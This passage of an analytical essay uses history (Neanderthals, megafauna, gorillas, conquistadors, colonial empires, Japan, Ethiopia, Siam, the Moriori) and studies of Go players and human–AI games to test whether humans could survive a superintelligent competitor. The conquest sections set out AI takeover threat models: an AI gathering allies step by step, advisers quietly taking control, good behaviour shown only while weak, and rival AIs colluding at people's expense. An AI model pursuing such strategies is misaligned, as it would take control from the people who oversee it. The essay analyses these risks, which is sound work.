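A tiny advantage in each contest makes the side that has it almost certain to win the whole line. If a band lasts about 20 years, modern humans who win 55% of contests replace the Neanderthals in about 10,000 years, compared with about 50,000 years by pure luck. Part of the disagreement comes from geography, since in Kolodny and Feldman's main version a newcomer can take any territory in Europe.

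Shultz and colleagues also point out that modern humans replaced archaic Africans and the Denisovans, relatives of the Neanderthals in Asia, as well as the Neanderthals. If each contest had been even, modern humans would have had a one in eight chance of winning all three. Shultz and colleagues also suspect that one-way migration depended on some advantage, because it is hard to see why only one of two evenly matched species could move into the other's territory. This seems right, although the advantage may have been only a larger homeland.

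### What "replaced" means

In 2004 *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* argued that modern humans had completely replaced the Neanderthals, with little or no interbreeding. Six years later geneticists published a draft of the Neanderthal genome, which showed that the two groups had interbred. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

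Amadei and colleagues worked out whether interbreeding could have made the Neanderthals disappear without anyone dying early. Small groups of modern humans join a Neanderthal community from time to time, and everyone has children together. If newcomers make up a fraction χ of the community each time, the Neanderthal share of its genes after j rounds is:

(1 − χ)^j

If five of every 100 members of a Neanderthal community are modern human newcomers each century, the Neanderthal share of its ancestry after 10,000 years is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. The model assumes that the supply of modern humans outside is practically unlimited and that the children of mixed couples are as healthy and fertile as anyone else.

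If this were the main explanation, the last Neanderthals should have had mostly modern human ancestry, but one who lived in Croatia about 40,000 years ago had only about 2 per cent, less than one who lived in Siberia some 80,000 years earlier. Amadei and colleagues reply that such individuals may have come from isolated communities that the newcomers seldom reached. That is possible, but most late Neanderthals whose DNA has been sequenced also seem to have had little modern human ancestry, so they would have to be exceptions too.

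It is still fair to say that modern humans replaced Neanderthals as a people with their own territory and way of life, but Neanderthal genes survive. Roughly 6.7 billion people live outside Africa, and about 2 per cent of their DNA is Neanderthal. That is as much DNA as in about 130 million complete Neanderthals, thousands of times as many as were ever alive at once. By a biologist's measure, the Neanderthals did very well. But there have been no Neanderthals to decide anything for 40,000 years, so they completely failed to cope.

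### Were Neanderthals less intelligent?

Nobody knows whether Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans. Their brains were about as large as ours, though longer and flatter. Some archaeologists, including Paul Mellars and Richard Klein, have argued that modern humans' more varied tools and art show that they had better minds. Others, including Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks, see no substantial difference in the archaeological record. Neanderthals made glue from birch bark and probably wore eagle talons as jewellery. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) refers to growing evidence that they used symbols and complex technology.

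Genetic evidence hasn't settled whether Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans either. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version of a gene called *TKTL1* produces more brain cells in laboratory tissue than the Neanderthal version does. Other geneticists soon found the Neanderthal version in some living people.

Sahlins (2026), in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'*, argues that theories of Neanderthal extinction often reflect the fears of the time. People worried about intelligent machines are likely to favour the idea that humans outsmarted the Neanderthals. A survey of specialists, *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (2021), found that most considered demography (population size, births and deaths) the main factor.

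The Neanderthals are therefore weak evidence that the more intelligent side wins, since the two species may have been equally intelligent. But if people much like us died out because their rivals were more numerous or better equipped, a competitor with those advantages might not need to be more intelligent than us to displace us.

### Mammoths and moas

Humans were clearly more intelligent than the large animals they met. Between about 50,000 and 5,000 years ago, at least 161 species of large mammals died out. Of the 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed more than a tonne, 11 are left.

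The pattern of losses points to people. The palaeontologists Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky (2006), in *Late Quaternary Extinctions*, calculated how many of the genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals over 44 kilograms each continent lost:

| Continent | Share of large mammal genera lost |
|---|---|
| Africa | 18% |
| Eurasia | 36% |
| North America | 72% |
| South America | 83% |
| Australia | 88% |

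Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, lost the fewest. The worst losses were on the continents where no kind of human had lived before *Homo sapiens* arrived. In 2014 Christopher Sandom and colleagues compared the losses around the world with the history of human settlement and with changes in climate. Human settlement explained the losses far better, while climate had at most a weak effect, and only in Eurasia.

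Climate change also doesn't easily explain the timing of the extinctions. Most of these species had survived several earlier ice ages and the warm periods that followed. Mammoths lived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, long after they had died out on the mainland, even though the island had warmed too. The clearest case is New Zealand, where people arrived around 1300. Within about 150 years, a population of probably fewer than 2,500 people had killed off all nine species of moa, giant flightless birds, while the climate did not change dramatically.

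The cause of the extinctions is not quite settled. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) notes that direct dates for them are scarce, and that there is evidence that environmental changes made some species more vulnerable. Footprints in New Mexico suggest that people were in North America more than 21,000 years ago, thousands of years before most of its large mammals vanished, so the arrival of people was evidently not enough to cause the extinctions. There may have been too few hunters at first. But human hunting, sometimes helped by climate, is by far the best explanation of the worldwide pattern.

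Hunters could wipe out a slow-breeding species by killing slightly more animals each year than it could replace. Suppose a herd of 10,000 would grow by 3 per cent a year without hunting, and hunters kill 5 per cent a year. The herd shrinks by 2 per cent a year, and after about 230 years fewer than 100 animals are left. No hunter would have seen much change in a lifetime, and quite possibly nobody ever realised what was happening. New Zealand also lost Haast's eagle, the largest eagle known, because people had eaten the moas it lived on.

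### Gorillas and human goodwill

Russell and others use gorillas to illustrate what might happen to humans. Gorillas are doing better in some places than in others. The figures are the latest widely used estimates, though some are several years old.

| Subspecies | Where it lives | Number | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland | Western central Africa | about 316,000 in 2018 | falling by about 2.7% a year |
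| Grauer's | Eastern Congo | about 6,800 | down from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s |
| Mountain | Rwanda, Uganda and Congo | 1,063 | rising |
| Cross River | Border of Nigeria and Cameroon | fewer than 300 | uncertain |

If western lowland gorillas have kept declining at their earlier rate, there are now about 250,000. People hunt them for meat and clear their forests, and about 80 per cent of the gorillas live outside protected areas. Disease has been just as bad. In 2002 and 2003 an Ebola outbreak killed about 5,000 gorillas in and around one sanctuary in the Republic of Congo.

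Grauer's gorillas lived in a war zone. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, refugees and armed groups entered eastern Congo in large numbers, and people opened mines in the forest and hunted gorillas to feed the miners. The humans were fighting each other, and this harmed the gorillas even though hardly anyone involved had anything against them.

Mountain gorillas show that humans can help another species recover when they make an effort. In the Virunga volcanoes, one of the gorillas' two homes, their number rose from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016. *Extreme conservation leads to recovery of the Virunga mountain gorillas* (Robbins et al., 2011) compared groups that were used to people with groups that were not. Guards and trackers visited the groups used to people every day, and vets treated their injuries and illnesses. Those groups grew by about 4 per cent a year, while the others, which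 had only ordinary protection, shrank slightly.

A stronger species can deliberately save a weaker one, even when some of its own members die doing so. Armed men have killed many of the rangers who protect the Virunga gorillas. But the history of the Rwandan side is less comforting. In 1969 the government took about 40 per cent of the gorillas' park so that farmers could grow pyrethrum, a daisy used to make insecticide. In the late 1970s there was a plan to put cattle on part of what remained. Conservationists stopped this largely by showing that tourists would pay to see gorillas. Since 2017, foreign visitors have had to pay $1,500 each for an hour with them.

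The mountain gorillas' survival depends on rich foreigners liking them, on peace between several human governments, and on no one finding a much more profitable use for the mountains. Protecting a thousand gorillas also costs little. The hundreds of thousands of western lowland gorillas, which live on far more land, haven't received the same goodwill. People relying on a stronger agent's kindness would be in a similar position, except that there are eight billion of them and they occupy most of the good land on Earth.

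### Rats, dogs and wheat

Some species have benefited greatly from humans. The world has at least 700 million dogs but only about 250,000 grey wolves. Wheat covers more than 200 million hectares. Domesticated mammals together weigh about 630 million tonnes, compared with about 20 million tonnes for wild land mammals.

Most domesticated species have lost their independence. The ears of wild wheat break apart when ripe and scatter the grain, but farmers have bred wheat that keeps its grain until somebody threshes it. In 1882 the Rothamsted research station in England left part of a wheat field unharvested, and four years later weeds had taken over and only a few stunted wheat plants were left. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, but the last of their wild ancestors, the aurochs, died in Poland in 1627, even though the king had banned aurochs hunting.

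Rats have survived centuries of human attempts to get rid of them. Brown rats live on human food and rubbish. They eat almost anything, hide well and can breed when they are about three months old. People began poisoning them with warfarin around 1950, and resistant rats appeared within a decade. Humans have kept places free of rats only where they could seal off or patrol the area, as on the island of South Georgia and in the Canadian province of Alberta.

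These histories suggest when to expect each of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Conditions that favour it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The weaker species is worth eating or uses land the stronger one wants, breeds slowly and has nowhere to hide | Moas, mammoths |
| Absorption | The two can have children together, and one greatly outnumbers the other | Neanderthals in part, Scottish wildcats |
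| Dependence | The weaker species is useful or likeable, or lives on what the stronger one produces | Dogs, wheat, mountain gorillas |
| Indifference | The stronger species wants nothing the weaker one has | Most life in the deep sea |

Humans may not stay indifferent to another species. The scaly-foot snail lives beside hot springs on the floor of the Indian Ocean, more than two kilometres down, and scientists didn't discover it until 2001. In 2019 it went on the international list of endangered species because mining companies had become interested in the metals around the springs.

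Whether the weaker side has usually lost depends on which species one counts. Most species that share the planet with humans still exist, but the premise is close to true for large, slow-breeding animals that live where people want to live. Humans are also large and slow-breeding, so they would find it hard to survive the way rats do. They can't have children with a machine, so absorption would have to mean something like joining their brains to computers. Dependence is therefore the most likely way to survive a much stronger competitor that wanted the same land and energy, though a dependent species does well only while the other still wants it. Unlike moa and gorillas, however, humans might understand what was happening to them and be able to negotiate or fight back with weapons.

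## Peoples who were conquered and peoples who were not

The peoples in this section did not differ in intelligence. Some had better weapons, larger organisations, more resistance to certain diseases or wider knowledge of the world, so their history is evidence about differences in power, not intelligence. It can still test premise 5, which is about weaker parties in general, not just less intelligent ones. It also gives some idea of how far a competitor could get without being cleverer than its opponents.

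### The war for Tenochtitlan

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had about 6 million inhabitants (Lakeman 2025, *Conquest of the Incas*). Its island capital, Tenochtitlan, one of the largest cities in the world, fell in August 1521.

Most of the people who took Tenochtitlan were from Mexico. Tlaxcala, a nearby state that the Aztecs had failed to absorb, fought the Spaniards in September 1519 and then joined them. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country. By the final siege, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies, so Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army.

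The historian Matthew Restall counts the story of a few hundred Spaniards toppling an empire among the myths of the conquest. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war. Restall went further in his 2018 book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review, Restall argues there that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula, a city that had recently deserted them for the Aztecs. In this account, the emperor Montezuma was never a prisoner, and kept the Spaniards near his zoo as curiosities.

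The zoo theory is hard to prove. But the traditional story comes largely from Cortés's own letters to the king, and Cortés had disobeyed orders and badly needed to appear in control. Whichever side was holding the other captive, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the city on 30 June 1520, after Montezuma's death, and killed a large part of their force.

Smallpox had arrived that spring with a second Spanish expedition, sent to arrest Cortés, and it reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. It killed Cuitlahuac, the emperor who had expelled the Spaniards, after a reign of 80 days. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) concludes that the death rate was several times higher than in Europe but below the 50% that some accounts give.

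The disease killed Cortés's allies too, including the Tlaxcalan lord who had argued for standing by him, but politically it helped him. A new Aztec ruler normally raided the subject towns to secure their obedience, but Cuitlahuac's young successor had no time to do this. Cortés won over the towns one by one, often by diplomacy. When local lords died, their people asked him to approve the replacements.

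Part of the Spanish advantage in disease was knowledge. Most Spaniards had caught smallpox as children, so Spain always had immune adults to nurse the sick, and people knew that nursing helped. In Mexico whole households fell ill at once, with nobody to fetch water or make bread. McCaa cites an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898 and 1899, in which 24 of the 421 infected people who accepted care died (6 per cent), compared with 74 per cent in a settlement that refused it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but nursing probably explains much of a gap that large.

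The Tlaxcalans had expected an empire of the kind they knew, which would collect tribute and let each city run its own affairs, but Spain wanted to rule directly. They kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, partly by reminding the Spanish king how loyal they had been. In a chapter of *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (Huber and Schwaller, 2025), Stephanie Wood finds little sign in Nahuatl documents that speakers of Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, thought of themselves as a conquered people. Many of them evidently kept a real say in local matters. But *Demographic catastrophe and its causes* describes epidemics in the 1540s and 1570s that were worse than the first one, and by 1600 the native population had fallen by more than half.

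### The ambush at Cajamarca

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men when he led 168 Spaniards into the Inca empire in 1532. Lakeman thinks the empire had perhaps 10 million people. Atahualpa had just won a three-year war for the throne against his half-brother Huáscar.

On 16 November Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards in the square at Cajamarca. He left his army outside the town and brought several thousand attendants, mostly unarmed. The Spaniards, who were hiding in the buildings around the square, killed at least 2,000 people and captured Atahualpa. None of the Spaniards died, and the army outside did not attack. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner and collected a huge ransom in gold, then had him killed anyway. Many of Huáscar's supporters welcomed the Spaniards as allies.

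Smallpox may have had less to do with this than most historians suggest. They usually say it killed the previous emperor, Huayna Capac, and so caused the war between his sons. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) finds the evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 thin and contradictory. Some other disease may have killed him.

The Incas came close to reversing the Spanish conquest. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had put on the throne as a puppet, secretly raised an enormous army and besieged them in Cuzco. According to HistoryNet, the city held 196 Spaniards and about 500 Chachapoya and Cañari allies. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city, and he withdrew to the mountains. He later sheltered some Spaniards who had lost a Spanish civil war. In 1544 they murdered him, apparently hoping to earn a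 pardon.

Capturing the emperor worked at Cajamarca because so many people were waiting for his orders. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to capture. They killed two Spanish governors, learned to fight on horseback and kept most of their land until the late nineteenth century.

### A small group with modest advantages

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that these conquests show an AI starting in one laboratory would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. Many people assume that it would, and that it would therefore need almost godlike technology. The conquistadors succeeded with a tiny share of the world's resources, even though they knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves.

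Afonso de Albuquerque was a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1507 and 1515, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo looked for a third case after thinking of the first two. Afonso's case is useful because neither plague nor civil war explains his success. In several battles his enemies had more guns than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain any of the three conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. He guesses that they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done when he met the Incas, who had never met anyone like him.

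In a later talk, Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, which can start small. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a country has 20 rival cities, each with a strength of 10, and the newcomers have a strength of 12. They could never defeat all 20 at once. But suppose they fight one city at a time, lose nothing, and can call on half the strength of every city they beat. After n victories:

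newcomers' strength = 12 + 5n

strength of the remaining cities = 200 − 10n

After 13 victories the newcomers have 77 and the remaining cities have 70 between them. At the start, the newcomers needed to be stronger than only one city, and any two cities could have stopped them by joining forces. After five victories, it would have taken four cities.

The best-known objection is that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the post, pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs. Africans were not as vulnerable to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even a loss of 90 per cent of the population would leave the conquistadors hopelessly outnumbered. A tenth of 6 million is 600,000 people, or 1,200 for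 each of Cortés's original men. For a time he limited his claim to periods of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that limit after reading three history books.

Counting survivors does not fully answer the objection, because an epidemic that kills an emperor and his officers can weaken an army out of proportion to the number of deaths. But most of the huge fall in Mexico's population came after the conquest and so cannot explain the victory of 1521.

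The conquistadors failed more often than Kokotajlo suggests when he says they did not have many failures. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. A Chinese fleet beat the Portuguese in 1521, the year Tenochtitlan fell, and again in 1522. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had been sent to arrest Cortés, later took about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. An AI that attempted a similar conquest might also fail, though people could not count on surviving every attempt.

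If the Tlaxcalans were making the main decisions, as Restall's corrections suggest, Spanish cunning explains less than Kokotajlo thinks. But the conquest is then an even clearer example of a small group winning a war in which other people did nearly all the fighting. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join the Spaniards, and probably thought they were using them. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in control, which could happen without anyone intending to hand the world to a machine.

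### Where Europeans had to ask permission

Elsewhere, Europeans remained weak for centuries. In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that the large armies and new tactics that changed war in Europe were rarely used in expeditions overseas. Before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, deferring to stronger states. The Portuguese settled in Macau in the 1550s with Chinese officials' permission, and they paid rent. Japan confined Dutch traders to a small artificial island at Nagasaki.

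The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686 and lost. Its envoys had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine before the Company could resume trading. In 1757, when the empire was collapsing, the Company won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal after bribing the local ruler's commander to change sides. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India.

Sharman probably gives too little credit to European ships and banks, which helped the Company long before steam engines. But he is right that a European visitor to Delhi in 1690 would have had little reason to expect British rule. The Company behaved well while it was weak and differently when it had the chance, even though it had not been hiding a plan to conquer India. A weak AI's good behaviour might be just as poor a guide to how it would act once it was powerful, even if the AI were sincere.

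In West Africa, disease protected the inhabitants from European conquest. In the early nineteenth century, nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year, mostly from fevers. Then Europeans learned to use quinine against malaria, which, together with steamboats and better rifles, helped them move into the interior. Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths in 1914.

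### Japan after 1853

In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned with a larger fleet the next year, and the government gave in. Treaties signed in 1858 limited the tariffs Japan could charge and let foreign consuls try their own nationals accused of crimes in Japan.

Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, resisted and learned how far behind they were. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and the ships of four nations destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns in 1864. Both domains then bought foreign weapons, and Satsuma sent students to Britain. In 1868 they led the overthrow of the old government.

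Japan's new government copied the West on a huge scale. From 1871 to 1873 many of its leading members toured America and Europe to study factories, schools, parliaments and armies. Japan hired thousands of foreign experts and replaced them with Japanese as soon as it could. It introduced conscription in 1873. By 1899 foreigners in Japan had to obey Japanese courts, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

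Japan had more advantages than the story of Perry's ships suggests. Its scholars had been reading Dutch books for generations, and by 1850 one domain had used a Dutch manual to build a furnace for casting iron cannon. Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 had been a warning. The great powers were also busy with the Crimean War, a rebellion in India and then the American Civil War.

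Some of Japan's neighbours paid for its success. It took Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910.

### Ethiopia and Siam

A British expedition defeated Ethiopia's emperor in 1868 and then left. Ethiopia mostly bought its weapons, though it also captured many modern rifles when it beat two Egyptian invasions in the 1870s. Emperor Menelik II bought tens of thousands more from competing European suppliers, including Italy, which hoped to control him.

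In 1889 Menelik II of Ethiopia signed a treaty with Italy. The Amharic text allowed him to deal with other powers through Italy, but the Italian text required him to, which would have made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate. He rejected the treaty, and Italy invaded. On 1 March 1896, near Adwa, about 100,000 Ethiopians, most of them with rifles, met about 17,000 troops under Italian command. The Italian columns got separated during a night march through badly mapped mountains. The Ethiopians destroyed them one after another, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

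Ethiopia's victory over Italy in the 1890s was close in one respect, because Menelik's army had nearly run out of food and would soon have had to go home. The victory lasted only about 40 years. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas, which Ethiopia could not match because it had bought its weapons in the 1890s without developing the industry to produce newer ones. Italy occupied the country until British and Ethiopian forces drove it out in 1941.

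Siam, now Thailand, survived mainly by making concessions. In 1855 it signed a treaty that gave Britain low tariffs and legal privileges, so Britain got most of the trade it wanted without a war. Siam's kings reorganised the government and hired advisers from several countries, including Belgium, Denmark and Germany, so that no one power would have too much influence. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam handed over most of what is now Laos. Over the next 16 years it gave up western Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain.

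Siam lay between British Burma to the west and French Indochina to the east. Britain and France each preferred an independent Siam to a common border with the other, and in 1896 they agreed to leave the central part of the country alone. Siam's diplomats were skilful, but they were also lucky in their country's location. Burma's last king had courted France too, and Britain annexed what was left of his country.

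These three countries are not a fair sample. In Africa only Ethiopia and Liberia escaped European rule. Egypt also bought modern weapons, railways and factories, but borrowed so heavily for them that it went bankrupt in 1876, and Britain occupied it in 1882. Sharman thinks that copying European armies often made states easier to defeat, and that irregular fighters gave Europeans more trouble. The Mapuche fit that view better than Japan does.

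### The Moriori

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. After a period of bloodshed several centuries ago, a chief named Nunuku forbade killing. Men could still settle a quarrel by fighting with sticks, but they had to stop as soon as one of them bled. The Moriori kept this law until 1835.

In November and December of that year, about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship with guns, clubs and axes. They had themselves lost land to other tribes in the Musket Wars, which began when some Māori obtained guns before others. There were about 1,700 Moriori. By most accounts the first shipload arrived ill and thirsty, and the Moriori cared for them.

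As the newcomers began to claim the land, the Moriori met to discuss how to respond. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, but two elders argued that Nunuku's law was a moral rule, not just a custom to follow when convenient. They agreed to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The Māori attacked before they received the offer. They killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only 101 Moriori were left.

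The Moriori might have lost anyway, since they had no guns and no recent experience of war. But they outnumbered the first shipload by about three to one, and they had a chance they did not take. They seem to have expected the invaders to treat them much as they would treat strangers. Bargaining works only if the rival gains something by agreeing, and these invaders could easily take everything they wanted.

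On the mainland, the other tribes bought muskets too. Once most of them had guns, attacking became much riskier, and the wars died down.

### What could still work against a superintelligence

Four things seem to have mattered most: how much time each people had, whether it could learn its rivals' methods, whether its rivals held each other back, and whether it was worth more to them as a partner than as a conquest.

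| People | Time to prepare | Learned the rival's methods | Rivals held each other back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztecs | About 2 years | A little | No | Conquered |
| Incas | Months | Too late | No | Conquered |
| Japan | 15 years to a new government | Yes | Partly | Independent |
| Ethiopia | 28 years | Bought weapons | Partly | Independent until 1936 |
| Siam | 38 years to the French attack | Partly | Yes | Independent but smaller |
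| Moriori | Weeks | No | No | Killed or enslaved |

*Time* helps only if the weaker side is catching up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival is ten times as capable and improves by 2 per cent a year, while the weaker side improves by 6 per cent. The gap closes after:

ln 10 ÷ (ln 1.06 − ln 1.02) ≈ 60 years

If the rival improves by 10 per cent a year, the gap never closes. Japan was trying to catch up with countries that improved slowly, at the pace of human engineers. People might be able to use the time before a superintelligence exists, but once it is improving itself, waiting would probably favour it.

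*Learning the rival's methods* worked for Japan because its engineers could understand anything that British engineers could. People could copy a weapon designed by a superintelligence if they understood it, but they could not copy the ability to design the next one. Ethiopia's experience in 1935 suggests that copied weapons eventually become outdated. People could use other AI systems to keep up, but they would then depend on allies they might not understand either, as the Tlaxcalans depended on the Spanish.

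*Divided rivals* look more promising, because several companies and countries are building advanced AI. If each AI system would rather leave people alone than let another take what people have, people could survive as Siam did. But Cortés fought another Spanish force during his war and ended up with more soldiers, and Britain and France settled some of their disputes at Siam's expense. Two superintelligences might likewise find it easier to make a deal with each other than to protect people.

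*Being useful* kept many conquered people alive but was often why they lost their freedom. The Spaniards needed Inca workers and forced thousands of them into the silver mines. Siam stayed independent because Britain could get what it wanted more cheaply by trading than by ruling. A superintelligence with capable robots might not need human labour, whether obtained by force or by trade.

When two groups of people fought, luck determined which side disease hurt more. A machine cannot catch smallpox, so an epidemic would weaken only the human side, unless it also stopped the people who kept the machine running.

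### Why the empires ended

AI Impacts lists the more hopeful objection that powerful countries do not usually wipe out weaker ones and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. That is true. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, and many of the new members are former colonies. If defeat by a superintelligence were like colonisation, people might eventually recover from it.

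However, the people who regained control of a country were not always those who had lost it. Mexico became independent in 1821, three centuries after the fall of Tenochtitlan, but people of Spanish descent held most of the power afterwards. Where settlers became the majority, as in Australia and the United States, the original inhabitants have not regained control. The Moriori now number more than a thousand, and a law passed by New Zealand's parliament in 2021 gave them an apology and compensation, but they do not govern the islands.

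Colonised peoples who regained control usually had advantages that people might lack against a superintelligence. They greatly outnumbered their rulers and had learned to use their rulers' weapons, laws and political ideas. Two world wars had exhausted the European powers, and many of their voters had come to think empire was wrong or too expensive.

The rulers also depended on the people they ruled. In the early twentieth century, roughly a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service administered about 300 million people. Indians did nearly all the work of government, from collecting taxes to running the trains, and made up most of the army. Strikes and boycotts could therefore make the country very hard to govern, and in 1946 a mutiny by Indian sailors added to Britain's doubts about how long it could rely on Indian forces. A superintelligence would be open to the same kind of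 pressure while it needed people to run its power stations and make its chips, but not after machines had taken over those jobs.

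## How individuals respond to a smarter agent

Premise 6 is that people would not respond well enough to escape the fate of earlier weaker parties. Nobody has faced a superintelligence yet, but many people have played against, argued with or taken advice from programs better than them at one task. Psychologists and economists have started to measure how people respond in these cases.

### Learning from the winner

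In March 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go player with 18 world titles, played five games against AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind. In *8 years later*, Lee admits that he expected to win easily and saw the match as a casual experiment. He lost four games and won one. At first he concluded that he "must study Go more", and other professionals evidently thought the same.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers used the program KataGo to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been after the best move. The quality of human play had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017.

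Players also departed from recorded sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, a move that did this scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.09 points.

Shin and colleagues concluded that memorising the programs' moves could not fully explain the players' improvement. About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also got better. By then, nearly every game had become unlike any earlier one, so players had nothing left to memorise. The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, but it is hard to think of anything other than the programs that could have ended 66 years of near-stagnation so suddenly.

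These players knew that the programs were stronger. Studying the programs improved their play, but not to the programs' level. The best humans still need a head start to win, unless they find a flaw to exploit.

People may also be able to learn ideas that no human has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. But four people is a tiny sample, and the researchers had first discarded any concepts they could not teach to another chess program. The experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many are beyond them.

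Go and chess programs are also good teachers, because anyone can replay their games and the programs aren't designed to hide how they win. Japan learned from Western engineers partly because it could hire them. But a superintelligence competing with people would have good reason to keep its best ideas to itself.

### Giving up

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. According to Inquirer's *Go grandmaster says computers 'cannot be defeated'*, he said that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also fallen out with South Korea's Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* describes an interview with Google Korea in which Lee compared playing AlphaGo to hitting a tennis ball against a wall, and learning Go from an AI to looking at the answer sheet.

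Lee later said in an interview that losing had felt like his "entire world was collapsing" (The Star, *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, 2024). He now gives lectures urging people to get to know AI before it surprises them as it surprised him. By July 2026 he was a special professor at a South Korean university (Jo, *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*, 2026). Giving up Go does not seem to have ruined his life, though he had other things to turn to.

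Economists have a reason to expect people to try less hard against a much stronger rival. Suppose a prize is worth £1,000. If extra effort raises a player's chance of winning from 45 to 50 per cent, the effort is worth £50. Against a much stronger rival, the same effort might raise the chance only from 1 to 1.5 per cent, which is worth £5, and the player may reasonably not bother.

In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), Jennifer Brown looked for this effect in professional golf during the period when Tiger Woods dominated the sport. When Woods was playing, other golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and about 0.6 more over the whole tournament. Even a fraction of a stroke can cost a golfer a lot of prize money. However, Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman re-examined the evidence and found no reliable effect. In a 2023 study of elite chess, Eren Bilen and Alexander Matros found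 that the presence of a superstar made other players perform worse if the superstar was far ahead of them, but better if the gap was small.

The nearest equivalent with a machine is an experiment by Alap Kshirsagar and colleagues (2019), in which 60 people competed with a robot at a dull task for real money. The researchers varied the robot's performance over ten rounds, and participants could see the results. When the robot performed better, people made slightly less effort, liked the robot less and felt less competent. People seem to dislike being outclassed even by a partner. In *Human–AI collaboration* (2026), participants generally preferred AI teammates whose performance was closer to their own, and minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it.

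This is modest evidence that people give up too easily, because the golfers took only one extra stroke every few tournaments. People who could lose everything would also have a much stronger reason to keep trying than people competing for a prize.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People sometimes treat machines worse than they treat people, even if they expect the machines to treat them well. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found this among Americans in 2021. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the experiments with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans.

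In one of the games, the first player can stop immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or can trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. A point was worth about two cents, so betrayal earned an extra 60 cents. This is how often the second player repaid the first player's trust:

| First player | United States | Japan |
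|---|---|---|
| A person | 75% | 66% |
| An AI | 34% | 56% |

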